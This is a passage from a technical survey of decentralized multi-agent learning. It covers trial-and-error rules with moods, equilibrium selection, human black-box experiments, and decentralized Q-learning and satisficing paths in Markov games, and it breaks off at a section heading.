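| Content, not experimenting | baseline | becomes watchful | no change | becomes hopeful |
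| Content, experimenting | another action at random | keeps old baseline | keeps old baseline | may adopt the new action and payoff |
| Watchful | baseline | becomes discontent | becomes content | becomes hopeful |
| Hopeful | baseline | becomes watchful | becomes content | becomes content with the new payoff |
| Discontent | any action at random | may accept the action and payoff | may accept the action and payoff | may accept the action and payoff |

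If a discontent agent accepts an action and its payoff, it takes them as its new baseline and becomes content. Otherwise it stays discontent and picks another random action in the next round.

The two versions of the rule differ only in the cells that contain "may". In Young's version, a content agent always adopts an experiment that raised its payoff, and a discontent agent accepts with a probability that does not depend on ε. In Pradelski and Young's version, both probabilities depend on ε and on the payoff.

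### How waiting protects an equilibrium

When a content agent plays its baseline action and its payoff changes, some other agent must have changed its action. The content agent cannot tell whether that change was a one-round experiment or a permanent switch, so it repeats its baseline action and checks its payoff again.

Suppose both agents in the climbing game are content at (b, b), with a baseline payoff of 7, and agent 1 tries a. Both receive −30. Agent 1 has gained nothing, so it returns to b. Agent 2 becomes watchful, plays b again, receives 7 and becomes content again, with its baseline unchanged. Under simple experimentation dynamics, agent 2 would have lowered its baseline to −30 after the first round, and under the two-mood rule, both agents would probably have become discontent.

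A lasting change by one agent does affect the other. At (c, c), where both agents receive 5, agent 1 can raise its payoff to 6 by moving to b. If it adopts b, agent 2 also receives 6. Agent 2 becomes hopeful after the first round at 6 and content, with a baseline of 6, after the second. If agent 2's payoff had instead been below 5 for two rounds in a row, it would have become discontent and started to search.

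Under Young's rule, leaving a profile that is not an equilibrium has resistance 1, because one agent can experiment, gain and keep the new action. Leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2, because either one agent has to experiment twice in a row, so that the others see a lasting change, or two agents have to experiment at the same time.

Young proved that in every interdependent game with at least one pure equilibrium, the agents play a pure equilibrium in as large a share of rounds as the designer wants, if ε is small enough. The game need not be weakly acyclic. If better replies cycle, some agent's payoff eventually falls for two rounds. That agent becomes discontent, and its random actions make the others discontent too. Once all of them are discontent, they can land on any profile, including an equilibrium that no series of better replies would reach.

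This argument requires interdependence, meaning that the agents can upset one another. Young gives a game with three agents in which agent 3 always receives the same payoff. The other two agents have an equilibrium if agent 3 plays the first of its two actions, but their best replies cycle forever if it plays the second. If agent 3 starts out content with the second action, it never changes it, so the three never reach the equilibrium. With only two agents, the theorem holds even without interdependence. It also holds when the agents fall into separate groups that do not affect one another, provided that each group is interdependent.

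### Choosing between equilibria

Young's rule doesn't tell a good equilibrium from a bad one. All of them have resistance 2 to leave, and discontent agents accept any payoff with a probability that does not shrink as ε does. Pradelski and Young's agents instead accept a payoff u when discontent, and an experiment that raised their payoff by Δ when content, with probabilities

ε^F(u) and ε^G(Δ)

where F(u) = φ₂ − φ₁u and G(Δ) = γ₂ − γ₁Δ. The slopes φ₁ and γ₁ are positive, so agents are more likely to accept higher payoffs and larger gains. For n agents, the designer must choose the four constants so that

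0 < F(u) < 1/(2n) and 0 < G(Δ) < 1/2

for every payoff and every gain that can occur in the game.

As under the two-mood rule, the probabilities with which discontent agents accept a profile multiply. If W is its welfare, entering it from the state in which everyone is discontent has resistance

F(u₁) + F(u₂) + … + F(uₙ) = nφ₂ − φ₁W

Leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2, and leaving any other profile has resistance 1 + G(S), where S is the largest gain any agent could get by switching alone. A profile's stochastic potential is the sum of all profiles' exit resistances, minus its own exit resistance, plus its entry resistance. Profiles that are hard to leave and easy to enter therefore have the lowest potentials.

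The bounds ensure that being an equilibrium counts for more than welfare. Since G is below 1/2, the resistance to leaving an equilibrium is more than 1/2 higher than the resistance to leaving any other profile. Entry resistances all lie between 0 and 1/2, so no difference in welfare can offset this gap. Welfare therefore only determines which equilibrium is selected.

Pradelski and Young proved that in an interdependent game with at least one pure equilibrium, the only stochastically stable states are those in which all agents are content at an equilibrium with the highest welfare of any equilibrium. Generic games, in which no agent gets the same payoff from two different profiles, are always interdependent.

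A game like the stag hunt illustrates this. Both hunters get 50 if they hunt stag together and 40 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 10 and the other gets 30. With F(u) = 0.1 − 0.001u and G(Δ) = 0.5 − 0.01Δ, leaving either equilibrium has resistance 2. To leave (stag, stag), for example, one hunter has to try hare twice in a row, which makes the other discontent. The discontent hunter's random choices can then make the first hunter discontent too. Once both are discontent, settling on stag has resistance 0.10 and settling on hare has resistance 0.12, so only (stag, stag) is stochastically stable. Adaptive play and log-linear learning would both select hare here.

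The potentials differ by only 0.02, however, and ε^0.02 is still about 0.76 when ε is one in a million. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how the hunters divide their time at any practical exploration rate. A steeper F widens the difference, but the bound of 1/(2n) keeps it below 0.125 in this game. In the climbing game, where the −30 payoff widens the payoff range, the difference between (a, a) and (b, b) stays below 0.05.

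The rule also compares payoffs between agents, because each agent's payoff enters its own acceptance probability. If a designer doubled one agent's payoffs and left F and G unchanged, its payoff would count twice as much in W. Pradelski and Young prove a second version for agents with different exploration rates and different acceptance functions within the same bounds. These agents still select an equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one agent better off without making another worse off, though it need not have the highest welfare.

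### The prisoner's dilemma again

The two-mood rule selects (A, A) in the dilemma where each agent gets 3/4 at (A, A) and 1/3 at (B, B), and where an agent who plays B alone gets 4/5 while the other gets 0. The four-mood rule can use F(u) = 0.24 − 0.24u and G(Δ) = 0.4 − 0.3Δ, which satisfy the bounds for two agents.

| Profile | Largest gain from switching alone | Resistance to leave | Resistance to enter | Stochastic potential |
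|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.05 | 1.385 | 0.12 | 4.72 |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.288 | 4.97 |
| (B, B) | none | 2 | 0.32 | 4.31 |

The potential of (B, B), for example, is 1.385 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 0.32 = 4.305. The state where both agents are discontent has a potential of 5.99, so only (B, B), which has the lowest welfare in the game, is stochastically stable.

Discontent agents still enter (A, A) more easily than any other profile, but they don't stay there long. With ε = 0.01, an agent that tries B at (A, A) gains 0.05 and adopts B 17% of the time. Its partner then receives 0 twice in a row and becomes discontent. This happens after about 300 rounds on average. At (B, B), an agent that tries A receives 0 and goes back to B, while its partner is hopeful for one round and then content again. The pair stays at (B, B) for about 4,000 rounds. It spends roughly 15% as long at (A,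 A) as at (B, B), and about 6% as long when ε = 0.001.

A designer who controls every agent and wants the highest total payoff should use the two-mood rule in a game like this one, because under that rule equilibria are no harder to leave than other profiles. In a team game, the two-mood and four-mood rules are designed to reach the same profile.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

If no pure equilibrium exists, every profile has an exit resistance of 1 + G(S), and the stochastically stable states are those that maximise

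φ₁W − γ₁S

Agents therefore trade welfare against the temptation to leave. Pradelski and Young give this example, with the row agent's payoff first.

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row agent plays B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

At every profile, one of the agents would rather switch.

| Profile | Welfare W | Largest gain S | W − S |
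|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| (A, B) | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| (B, A) | 47 | 6 | 41 |
| (B, B) | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The selection depends only on the ratio of the slopes, γ₁/φ₁. The rule selects (A, A) up to a ratio of 3.25, which includes the case of equal slopes, (B, A) between 3.25 and about 5.67, and (B, B) above that. (B, B) has the lowest welfare, but no agent can gain more than 3 by deviating from it. A designer who cares about welfare should therefore make F steep and G nearly flat, so that agents accept large and small gains with almost the same probability.

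### Agents that stop exploring at the top

Taupin and colleagues' Improved Trial and Error Learning (ITEL) adapts Pradelski and Young's rule. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a content agent with a baseline payoff of 1 never experiments. The designer may also set F and G to 0 for a payoff of 1, so that agents accept it readily.

A profile that gives every agent a payoff of 1 is therefore absorbing. In an interdependent game with such a profile, agents reach one with probability 1 and never leave, as they do under Taupin and colleagues' two-mood version. Dividing the two warehouse robots' payoffs by 10 gives them 1 for meeting at bay A and 0.6 for meeting at bay B. If they are content at B and ε = 0.01, both try A in the same round about once in 10,000 rounds, and then they stay at A permanently.

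In games without such a profile, the results are the same as Pradelski and Young's. The bounds are slightly more flexible, with F at most F₀/n, G below G₀, and F₀ + G₀ at most 1. Pradelski and Young's bounds are the case where F₀ and G₀ are both one-half. A designer who chooses a small G₀ can let F vary over nearly twice the range, which widens the gap between good and bad equilibria.

The designer has to know the highest payoff. If the estimate is too high, no agent ever records a payoff of 1, and the agents keep exploring as before. If it is too low and the software cuts off larger payoffs at 1, the agents can permanently stop exploring at a mediocre profile.

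### Random payoffs

Taupin and colleagues propose RITEL for random payoffs. Agents make the same moves as in ITEL, but only at the end of each block of τ rounds, using their average payoff over the block. These averages are grouped into bins of width δ, and an agent treats its own bin and the two adjacent bins as "equal to baseline". Without the adjacent bins, an agent whose true average lay on the edge between two bins would keep changing its mood because of random variation alone.

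The designer has to choose τ and δ together. By a standard inequality for averages of payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of a block is too high by δ or more is at most

e^(−2τδ²)

and the same limit applies to averages that are too low. If the block length is τ₀ · ln(1/ε), rounded up, this equals at most ε^(2τ₀δ²), so such an error has a resistance of at least 2τ₀δ². The theorem requires

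2τ₀δ² ≥ 1

which makes a misleading average at least as rare as an experiment. An agent has to see a low payoff in two blocks running before it becomes discontent, so false alarms at an equilibrium have a total resistance of at least 2, the same as for leaving by experiments.

The table gives the shortest blocks that satisfy the condition when ε = 0.01.

| Bin width δ | Smallest τ₀ | Rounds per block |
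|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 231 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 922 |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 5,757 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 23,026 |

Halving the bin width makes the blocks four times as long, while reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens them by only 50%. Taupin and colleagues concede that bins fine enough to identify the exact best equilibrium would probably require unreasonably long blocks. Blocks can be shorter if the designer knows that payoffs vary little. For a known standard deviation of at most 0.05, a sharper inequality cuts the blocks for δ = 0.02 from 5,757 rounds to about 520.

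Using bins also makes the guarantee approximate. The game must be interdependent enough that every proper subset of agents can change some outsider's average payoff by at least 3δ. If a pure equilibrium exists and F and G are linear, the agents then spend nearly all their time at one of two kinds of profile. Either every agent's average payoff is within 2δ of the maximum, or no agent can gain more than 3δ by switching alone and welfare is close to that of the best equilibrium. Taupin and colleagues state that welfare can fall short by up to 2δ, but their inequalities allow a shortfall of 2δ for each agent, or 2nδ in total.

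This is enough to avoid the mistake of Ramesh and colleagues' agents, which choose the lucky bay B, where welfare averages 1.4, over bay A, where it averages 1.5. With δ = 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.08, so RITEL selects A. With δ = 0.1, each robot's averages of 0.75 at A and 0.7 at B fall into the same bin, so the robots have no reason to prefer either bay.

Coarse bins can also raise welfare by accident. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.1, an agent that tries B at (A, A) sees its average rise from 0.75 to 0.8, which is at most one bin higher, so it goes back to A. Leaving (A, A) then has resistance 2, the same as leaving (B, B), but (A, A) is easier to enter, so the agents favour it even though it is not an equilibrium. With δ = 0.02, they notice the gain and end up at (B, B) again.

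### Do people learn this way?

Neither Young nor Pradelski and Young offer their rules as a description of human behaviour, but people who know only their own payoffs can be tested for similar habits. Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, used data from 236 people in 16 sessions, who made 80 decisions each. In every round, each person received 40 coins and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by a rate e and split it equally among four people, so a person who contributed c coins received

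(e/4) · (total contributions of the four) + 40 − c

In half of the rounds e was 1.6, so each contributed coin returned only 0.4 to its owner. Each player then always did best by contributing nothing. If all four did this, they received 40 each, whereas they would have received 64 each by all contributing everything. In the other half e was 6.4, so each contributed coin returned 1.6 to its owner. Contributing everything was then best for both the individual and the group, and all four received 256 each if they all did so.

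In the black-box condition, participants did not know that they were playing a game. The instructions described a box that turned coins into other coins by a mathematical function with a random component. Participants saw only their own contributions and payoffs, and the computer put them into new groups of four every round. The main analysis covers 4,960 decisions from the eight sessions that began with this condition.

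| What participants did next | After a steady or rising payoff | After a falling payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change, in coins | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Standard deviation of changes, in coins | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Went back to the earlier contribution after trying a new one | 8% | 21% |

All four differences were statistically significant at the 1% level and in the direction expected under trial-and-error rules. People searched more often and more widely after a loss, and were more likely to undo a change that had lowered their payoff. They were also more inclined to keep going in a direction that had worked. After raising a contribution, they cut the next one by 1.6 coins on average if their payoff had stayed the same or risen, and by 6.5 if it had fallen.

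The participants' behaviour matches the four-mood rule only loosely. A content agent with ε = 0.01 would repeat its action in 99% of rounds, but participants changed theirs in two-thirds of rounds even when their payoffs had not fallen. The waiting moods fit worse, because an agent that follows the rule repeats its action after a first fall in payoff, while participants changed their contribution at once 77% of the time. Nax and colleagues also looked at people who had just made the same contribution twice, so that only others could have changed their payoff. These people were still about 13% more likely to change their contribution immediately after a fall than after a rise. Simpler habits, such as staying after a win and switching after a loss, would produce much of the same pattern.

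The asymmetries also persisted when participants knew the rules and saw what the others in their group had contributed, with one exception for returning to an earlier contribution at the high rate.

With e = 1.6, average contributions started near the level expected from random choice and drifted towards zero over the 20 rounds, as the four-mood rule would predict, since contributing nothing is the only equilibrium. With e = 6.4, some people reached full contribution and others never did. Nax and colleagues suggest that variable payoffs may have slowed learning. Each coin that another person contributed added 1.6 to a participant's payoff at the high rate and 0.4 at the low rate, so the other three people's choices changed that payoff four times as much.

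## Learning when actions change the state of the environment

Under the rules with moods, an agent judges an action by the payoff it receives in the same round. This works in a repeated game, where agents face the same payoff table every round. But when two warehouse robots drive to a loading bay, each move changes where they are and therefore what payoffs they can get later, and most moves on a good route bring no immediate payoff.

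A Markov game adds a state to capture this. In each round, every agent sees the current state x and picks an action. The state and the action profile together determine each agent's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy assigns an action, or a set of action probabilities, to every state. Agent i tries to maximise its discounted total payoff from every starting state x,

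Vᵢ(x) = E[ uᵢ(x₀, a₀) + γ · uᵢ(x₁, a₁) + γ² · uᵢ(x₂, a₂) + … ], with x₀ = x

where γ is the discount factor. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its total from any state by changing its own policy alone.

A single payoff now reveals little about a policy. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, simulate two agents who share a cost in each round and want to keep it low. In the high-cost state, they can pay 10 and remain there with probability 95%. Or they can both choose action 2 and pay 13, which takes them to the low-cost state with probability 95%. With a discount factor of 0.8, the extra 3 is worth paying if starting the next round in the low-cost state saves more than

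3 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

in later costs. An agent that compared only the two immediate costs would always pay 10.

Baseline payoffs also fail when actions change the state, because under the two-mood rule an agent would become discontent whenever the state changed, even if no agent had changed its policy. To judge a policy, an agent has to follow it for many rounds while the others keep theirs fixed.

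### Holding policies still for a phase

Arslan and Yüksel adapt the best-reply process with inertia to agents who know neither the other agents' policies nor how the state changes. They divide time into exploration phases that are the same for everyone. In each phase, every agent does the following:

1. It keeps one baseline policy. In each round it plays that policy's action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any of its actions at random.
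2. It runs ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate that falls each time it revisits a state and action.
3. At the end, it lists every policy whose action in each state has a Q-value within a tolerance δ of the best.
4. It updates its baseline policy as in the best-reply process with inertia, treating every policy on the list as a best reply.
5. It resets its Q-values and starts the next phase.

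During a phase, each agent faces an environment with fixed probabilities, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies again. The agent learns its best reply to partners who sometimes explore, which may differ from its best reply to their baseline policies. The exploration rate ρ therefore has to be small.

The tolerance δ compensates for the remaining error. Let g be the smallest gap between any two unequal Q-values that an agent could face. If δ is g/2 and every learned value is less than g/4 from its true value, equally good actions appear less than g/2 apart and unequal ones appear more than g/2 apart, so the agent treats only the equally good actions as tied. However, a designer rarely knows g, because calculating it requires a full model of the game.

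Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic Markov games. The best-reply paths now run through joint policies instead of action profiles, and a best reply has to be best from every state. All team games qualify. The agents must also be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of joint actions, since they could not learn about a state that they can never revisit. If ρ and δ are small enough, the theorem has three parts:

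- If all phases are long enough, the baseline policies form an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, in every phase after some point.
- If the phases grow without limit, this probability tends to 1.
- If they grow fast enough, the agents settle permanently on one equilibrium with probability 1.

These guarantees concern the baseline policies, while the agents' actual play keeps its random actions.

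Another version of the algorithm covers games in which best replies cycle but other improvements lead out of the cycle. Each agent also picks one alternative policy at random per phase and learns its value from the same data. It switches, with inertia, if the alternative is better in some state and no worse in any. An agent with five actions and ten states has almost ten million policies to test, one per phase.

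### How long the phases had to be

Arslan and Yüksel tested their algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma in which the state is an imperfect signal of whether both agents cooperated in the last round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects alone gets 2, and its partner gets −1. If the agents are patient and the signal is reliable enough, there are two equilibria. In one, both always defect. In the other, both cooperate after a signal of cooperation and defect otherwise.

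They ran 1,000 phases from each of the 16 joint policies, with ρ = 0.1 and an inertia of 0.5. They also ran the exact best-reply process, in which agents know their best replies.

| Rounds per phase | Phases at an equilibrium | Phases matching the exact process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | 53% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
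| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With 1,000 rounds per phase, the agents were nearly always at an equilibrium, but about 30% of the time small learning errors had led them to a different equilibrium from the one reached with exact best replies.

One of the published settings is probably a misprint. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability e. An agent that defects after a signal of cooperation gains 1 at once and lowers the chance of another such signal by 1 − 2e. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if

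γ · (1 − 2e) ≥ 1/2

so e can be at most 25%, however patient the agents are. The paper gives 30%, which would leave permanent defection as the only equilibrium, and the two processes could then hardly have disagreed so often.

### Why the equilibrium can be poor

Neither equilibrium in this game is as good as constant cooperation, which would give each agent a reward of 1 per round. In the cooperative equilibrium, signal errors make the pair switch between cooperation and defection, so in the long run they cooperate in only half of all rounds and receive an average of 0.5. In the other equilibrium, permanent defection, they receive 0. The algorithm does not favour either equilibrium, because agents compare their own policies within a phase but do not compare results across phases.

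The loss can be as large as one likes. In an example that Yongacoglu and colleagues give, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. Each pays a cost of k if both choose 1 and gains k if both choose 2. If they choose differently, each pays k + 1. Both matching profiles are equilibria, and the difference in each agent's discounted total is

2k / (1 − γ)

With k = 10 and γ = 0.8, it is 100.

### Aspirations drawn from recent scores

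Yongacoglu and colleagues keep the exploration phases and give each agent a memory of how well it has done. At the end of phase k, an agent adds up the learned values of its baseline actions over all states. This is its score Sₖ, and it doesn't depend on which state the game happens to be in at the time. If higher values are better, its aspiration level is

max(Sₖ₋₁, …, Sₖ₋W) − d

the best score of the last W phases, less a small tolerance d. An agent whose score reaches this level is satisfied. It best-replies with inertia, but with a small probability σ it conducts a policy experiment and adopts one of all its policies at random. A dissatisfied agent experiments with a higher probability κ, and the designer may choose what it does the rest of the time.

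The aspiration resembles the record in safe experimentation dynamics, except that old scores expire. They expire because learned scores contain errors, and a single overestimate would otherwise set an aspiration that no policy could reach. Satisfied agents have to keep experimenting because a mediocre policy meets the aspiration if the last W phases were all mediocre.

The method is for common interest games, in which some joint policies are best for every agent and all others are strictly worse for every agent. Team games and the stag hunt are common interest games, but the one-round prisoner's dilemma is not. Because all agents in a common interest game do best under the same joint policies, each can tell from its own score alone whether the group has found one of these policies.

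If the agents could judge this without error, they would spend at least the following share of phases at a best joint policy:

1 − G / (G + R)

G, the sum of all agents' σ, limits how often any agent leaves a best joint policy. R is the product of κ/m over all agents, where m is the number of deterministic policies an agent has. R is a lower bound on the probability that dissatisfied agents all choose their parts of a best joint policy in one phase. Making σ small compared with R brings the share close to 1. But m grows exponentially with the number of states. Two agents with two actions and ten states have 1,024 policies each, so R is at most about one in a million.

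Yongacoglu and colleagues prove three theorems, all under the assumption that agents can get from any state to any other and rarely explore within phases.

The main theorem covers common interest games. The designer fixes κ, then chooses σ small enough for that κ, then a long enough window W, and finally long enough phases. The probability that the joint policy is optimal is then eventually as close to 1 as the designer wants.

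Another theorem covers weakly acyclic games. If dissatisfied agents also best-reply with inertia when they are not experimenting, and κ is small as well, then with high probability the agents are at an equilibrium, which is a best joint policy if the game also has common interests.

The remaining theorem replaces the moving aspiration with a fixed one, for designers who know what good performance looks like. It assumes that each joint policy satisfies either every agent or none, and that at least one satisfies every agent. If satisfied agents experiment less and less, dissatisfied ones keep experimenting and the phases lengthen fast enough, the agents converge with probability 1 to a joint policy that satisfies them all. If the aspiration levels are too low, the agents may settle on a mediocre joint policy. If the levels do not meet the theorem's assumption, agents that best-reply with inertia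 still spend most phases at an equilibrium or in a cycle that further best replies do not leave.

The simulations use the game with costs of 10 and 13, where each agent has four deterministic policies. The best joint policy is for both agents to choose the action with the same number as the state. Three other joint policies are also equilibria, such as both agents always choosing action 1. The table shows the share of phases at the best joint policy.

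| Aspiration | Behaviour when not experimenting | κ | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.005 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From recent scores | best replies with inertia | σ + 0.1 | 64% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| From recent scores | keep the policy | 1 | 43% | 78% | 86% | 95% |
| Fixed | best replies with inertia | σ + 0.2 | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Fixed | keep the policy | σ + 0.2 | 24% | 56% | 72% | 91% |

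In the second row, the agents search entirely at random, so R is 1/16. The formula's lower bounds are then 38%, 76%, 86% and 97%, close to the measured shares. The last measured share is slightly below its bound, probably because agents sometimes misjudge their scores when they learn from 5,000 rounds per phase. Best replies helped the agents with a fixed aspiration a great deal, and most when σ was large. The rows differ in phase length, from 5,000 to 10,000 rounds, so small differences between the other pairs mean little.

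### Paths that only dissatisfied agents can bend

Aspirations help only where the agents' interests agree. For other games, *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) drops the requirement that agents move to best replies. An agent is satisfied, and keeps its policy, if it could gain at most ε by changing policy. A dissatisfied agent may switch to any policy, even one that is worse for it. A sequence of joint policies that meets these two conditions is a satisficing path. The best-reply process with inertia follows such paths, as do many other rules.

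In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same side and player 2 wins if they differ. Best replies cycle forever, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Suppose both start by always choosing heads, so that only player 2 is dissatisfied. Player 2 then switches to heads 40% of the time. It now wins 60% of rounds but would win 100% by always choosing tails, so it remains dissatisfied. Player 1 wins 40% and would win 60% with tails, so it becomes dissatisfied too. Both may now change to any strategy, so they may reach the equilibrium in the next step.

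Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a path to an approximate equilibrium exists from every starting point in any two-player Markov game. When only one player is dissatisfied, either it can make its partner dissatisfied too, as in matching pennies, or it can shift gradually towards a best reply while its partner stays satisfied.

They prove the same for symmetric games with any number of players, where all agents have the same actions and the rules do not depend on which agent is which. Agents with the same policy are then either all satisfied or all dissatisfied. The proof starts with any group that shares a policy. If the group is satisfied but an agent outside it is not, that agent can copy the group. If the group is dissatisfied, all its members can copy an agent outside it. The group grows at every step until the agents reach an equilibrium or all have the same policy. If that shared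 policy leaves them dissatisfied, they may all switch to an equilibrium at once.

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) settles the question for all finite single-state games, with any number of players and no symmetry requirement. Its proof relies on steps in which dissatisfied agents make themselves worse off, so an agent that accepts only improvements might be unable to follow the path.

The learning algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues searches for a satisficing path at random. Each agent chooses from a finite grid of randomised policies. In each phase, it learns what its current policy earns from each state and what the best reply would earn. If the difference is at most ε plus a small tolerance in every state, it keeps its policy. Otherwise, it sometimes picks a policy from the grid at random. If a satisficing path leads from every point on the grid to an approximate equilibrium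 on the grid, the agents eventually follow one and stop changing policies. This condition holds in symmetric games if all agents use the same, sufficiently fine grid. In other games, the proofs that a path exists do not guarantee that it stays on the grid.

The theorem for the learning algorithm guarantees an approximate equilibrium with high probability if phases are long enough. It doesn't bound the number of phases needed, and finding equilibria in Markov games is hard in general. In a test with two states, the agents played a coordination game in one state and a prisoner's dilemma in the other, with phases of 50,000 rounds. Of 250 trials, 5.6% were at an approximate equilibrium in the first phase, 36% in the tenth, 73% in the 25th and 91% in the 50th. Each agent had up to about 10,000 policies to choose from, so random search would have been slow, but the agents usually took a small step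 towards a best reply instead. With ε = 2, each agent at an approximate equilibrium earned more than 80% of what it could have earned in one state and more than 85% in the other.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

All these algorithms keep a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, so they need a finite set of states that every agent can observe. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the approach to continuous states, such as wind speed, and proves that the agents' policy updates are close to best replies.

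Partial observation is harder, because the best action may depend on everything an agent has seen so far. Different agents also see different things and may draw inconsistent conclusions about the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give an algorithm for a restricted class of games in which agents need no messages. It assumes that

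- each agent has a local state that only its own actions and chance can change, although payoffs depend on everyone's states and actions
- the payoffs in each step have a potential, as in a potential game
- old observations become less informative at a steady rate
- every observation has at least some minimum probability in every local state.

A robot's position and a turbine's yaw angle fit the first assumption. The wind that reaches the turbine does not, because it depends on the turbines in front of it.

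Because old observations matter less and less, an agent can base its policy on its last m observations and the actions between them. If the influence of earlier information shrinks by a factor 1 − r per step, this changes the value of a policy over H steps by at most

4H² · (1 − r)^(m−1)

Each agent treats the window as its state and keeps its policy fixed for many episodes, taking some actions at random. It then uses its own data to estimate how windows follow one another and the reward from each action, and shifts its probabilities part of the way towards the best action for each window. These partial shifts, which shrink over time, serve as inertia, because agents that all moved fully to their best replies could cycle.

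Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, at least one of the joint policies reached during learning is an approximate equilibrium, even against agents that use their whole history. The theorem doesn't identify which one, and no agent can check the others' incentives. It also requires the learning policies to visit often enough the windows that matter for best replies. The amount of data needed grows faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy, but not exponentially with the number of agents.

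Their simulations perform much better than the theory guarantees. In one, two users share a radio channel for six steps, and each sees its own queue correctly only 55% of the time. With a rate r of about 0.004 and a window of five, the formula allows an error of about 142, although no user can earn more than 6 in total. In the simulation, the most that either user could gain by deviating fell by a factor of 10 to 100 within about 20 updates, then levelled off, at a lower value for longer windows.

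In the other simulation, two robots cross a 3 × 3 grid with a narrow passage. They incur a penalty if they share a cell before reaching the goal, and each sees its true position 57% of the time. Robots that used only the latest observation did not learn to reach the goal and had a combined payoff of about −19. The payoff was 5.15 with a window of two and 5.32 with a window of three. Each run took 100 updates with a million episodes per update. The goal violates the assumption about fading information, because a robot that is certain it has arrived never revises this belief.

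### What the agents have to share

Even without messages, a designer has to give the agents several things in common, of which the state signal is the most demanding. Yongacoglu and colleagues mention a surface that moves small objects with jets of air, where an overhead camera shows every valve's controller the object's position. Traffic delays in a navigation app would serve the same purpose. Such a signal is a broadcast and may also reveal what other agents have done. In Arslan and Yüksel's prisoner's dilemma, an agent can usually infer from the state whether its partner cooperated. Turbines that measure only their own power have no such signal.

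The agents also need the same rule and phase schedule. Their inertia, exploration rates, tolerances and score window lengths may differ, within limits that depend on the game.

In the table for the prisoner's dilemma, agents with ten rounds per phase are at an equilibrium only about a quarter of the time, because the phases are too short and agents switch policies on the basis of a handful of payoffs. When phases are out of step, an agent's data come from a mixture of environments.

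Suppose robot 1 spends a phase of 1,000 rounds at the worse loading bay, B, and tries A in 5% of rounds. Robot 2 is at B for the first 700 rounds and then moves to A as a policy experiment. Ignoring robot 2's other random actions, robot 1's averages at the end are 3 for A and 4.2 for B, so it stays at B even though robot 2 left 300 rounds earlier. Extending both robots' phases wouldn't help if the overlap stayed the same.

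A constant learning rate helps because it gives recent payoffs more weight. At a rate of 0.1, the 15 successful visits to A after robot 2's move raise the estimate for A from 0 to about 7.9, and the estimate for B falls to almost 0. However, the estimates keep fluctuating even when no agent changes policy. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) uses constant learning rates in a version of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm where agents choose their own phase lengths. It proves that this version still reaches equilibrium with high probability, under suitable conditions on the phase lengths and learning rates.

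## Setting the parameters and estimating how long it takes

The guarantees for rules with moods hold in the limit as ε goes to zero. A designer also needs to know how small ε has to be and how many rounds the agents will need, but the theorems give neither number. A smaller ε makes agents more selective but also slower to leave a poor profile.

### How long agents wait before exploring

Under the two-mood rule, n content agents wait on average about

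1 / (n · ε^c)

rounds before any of them experiments. With two agents, ε = 0.001 and c = 2, this is 500,000 rounds. Ten agents with ε = 0.01 and c = 10 wait 10¹⁹ rounds, or about 300 billion years at one round per second. If they settle at a poor profile, they stay there for good.

A larger ε shortens the wait but makes the outcome of each search less reliable. The table shows this for the prisoner's dilemma where both agents get 3/4 at (A, A) and 1/3 at (B, B), and an agent that plays B alone gets 4/5 while the other gets 0. The table counts only rounds in which both agents accept at once, but they can also accept one after the other, which shortens searches slightly.

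| ε | Rounds until an agent experiments (c = 2) | Rounds a search lasts | Searches that end at (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 8 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 36 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 124 | 98% |

At ε = 0.1, the pair spends about a seventh of its time searching, and a third of its searches end at the wrong profile. At ε = 0.001, it almost always finds (A, A), but when it does settle elsewhere, it stays there for half a million rounds.

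The same formula can be used to judge published simulations, which often run for one to ten million rounds. In T rounds, content agents make about T · n · ε^c experiments. For three agents with ε = 0.001 and c = 3, this is 0.03 experiments in ten million rounds. If a run of that length shows three agents repeatedly changing profiles, the experimenters must have used a larger ε or a smaller c. If the agents start out discontent and never experiment after settling, the run shows only how their first search ended.

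### Choosing ε and c

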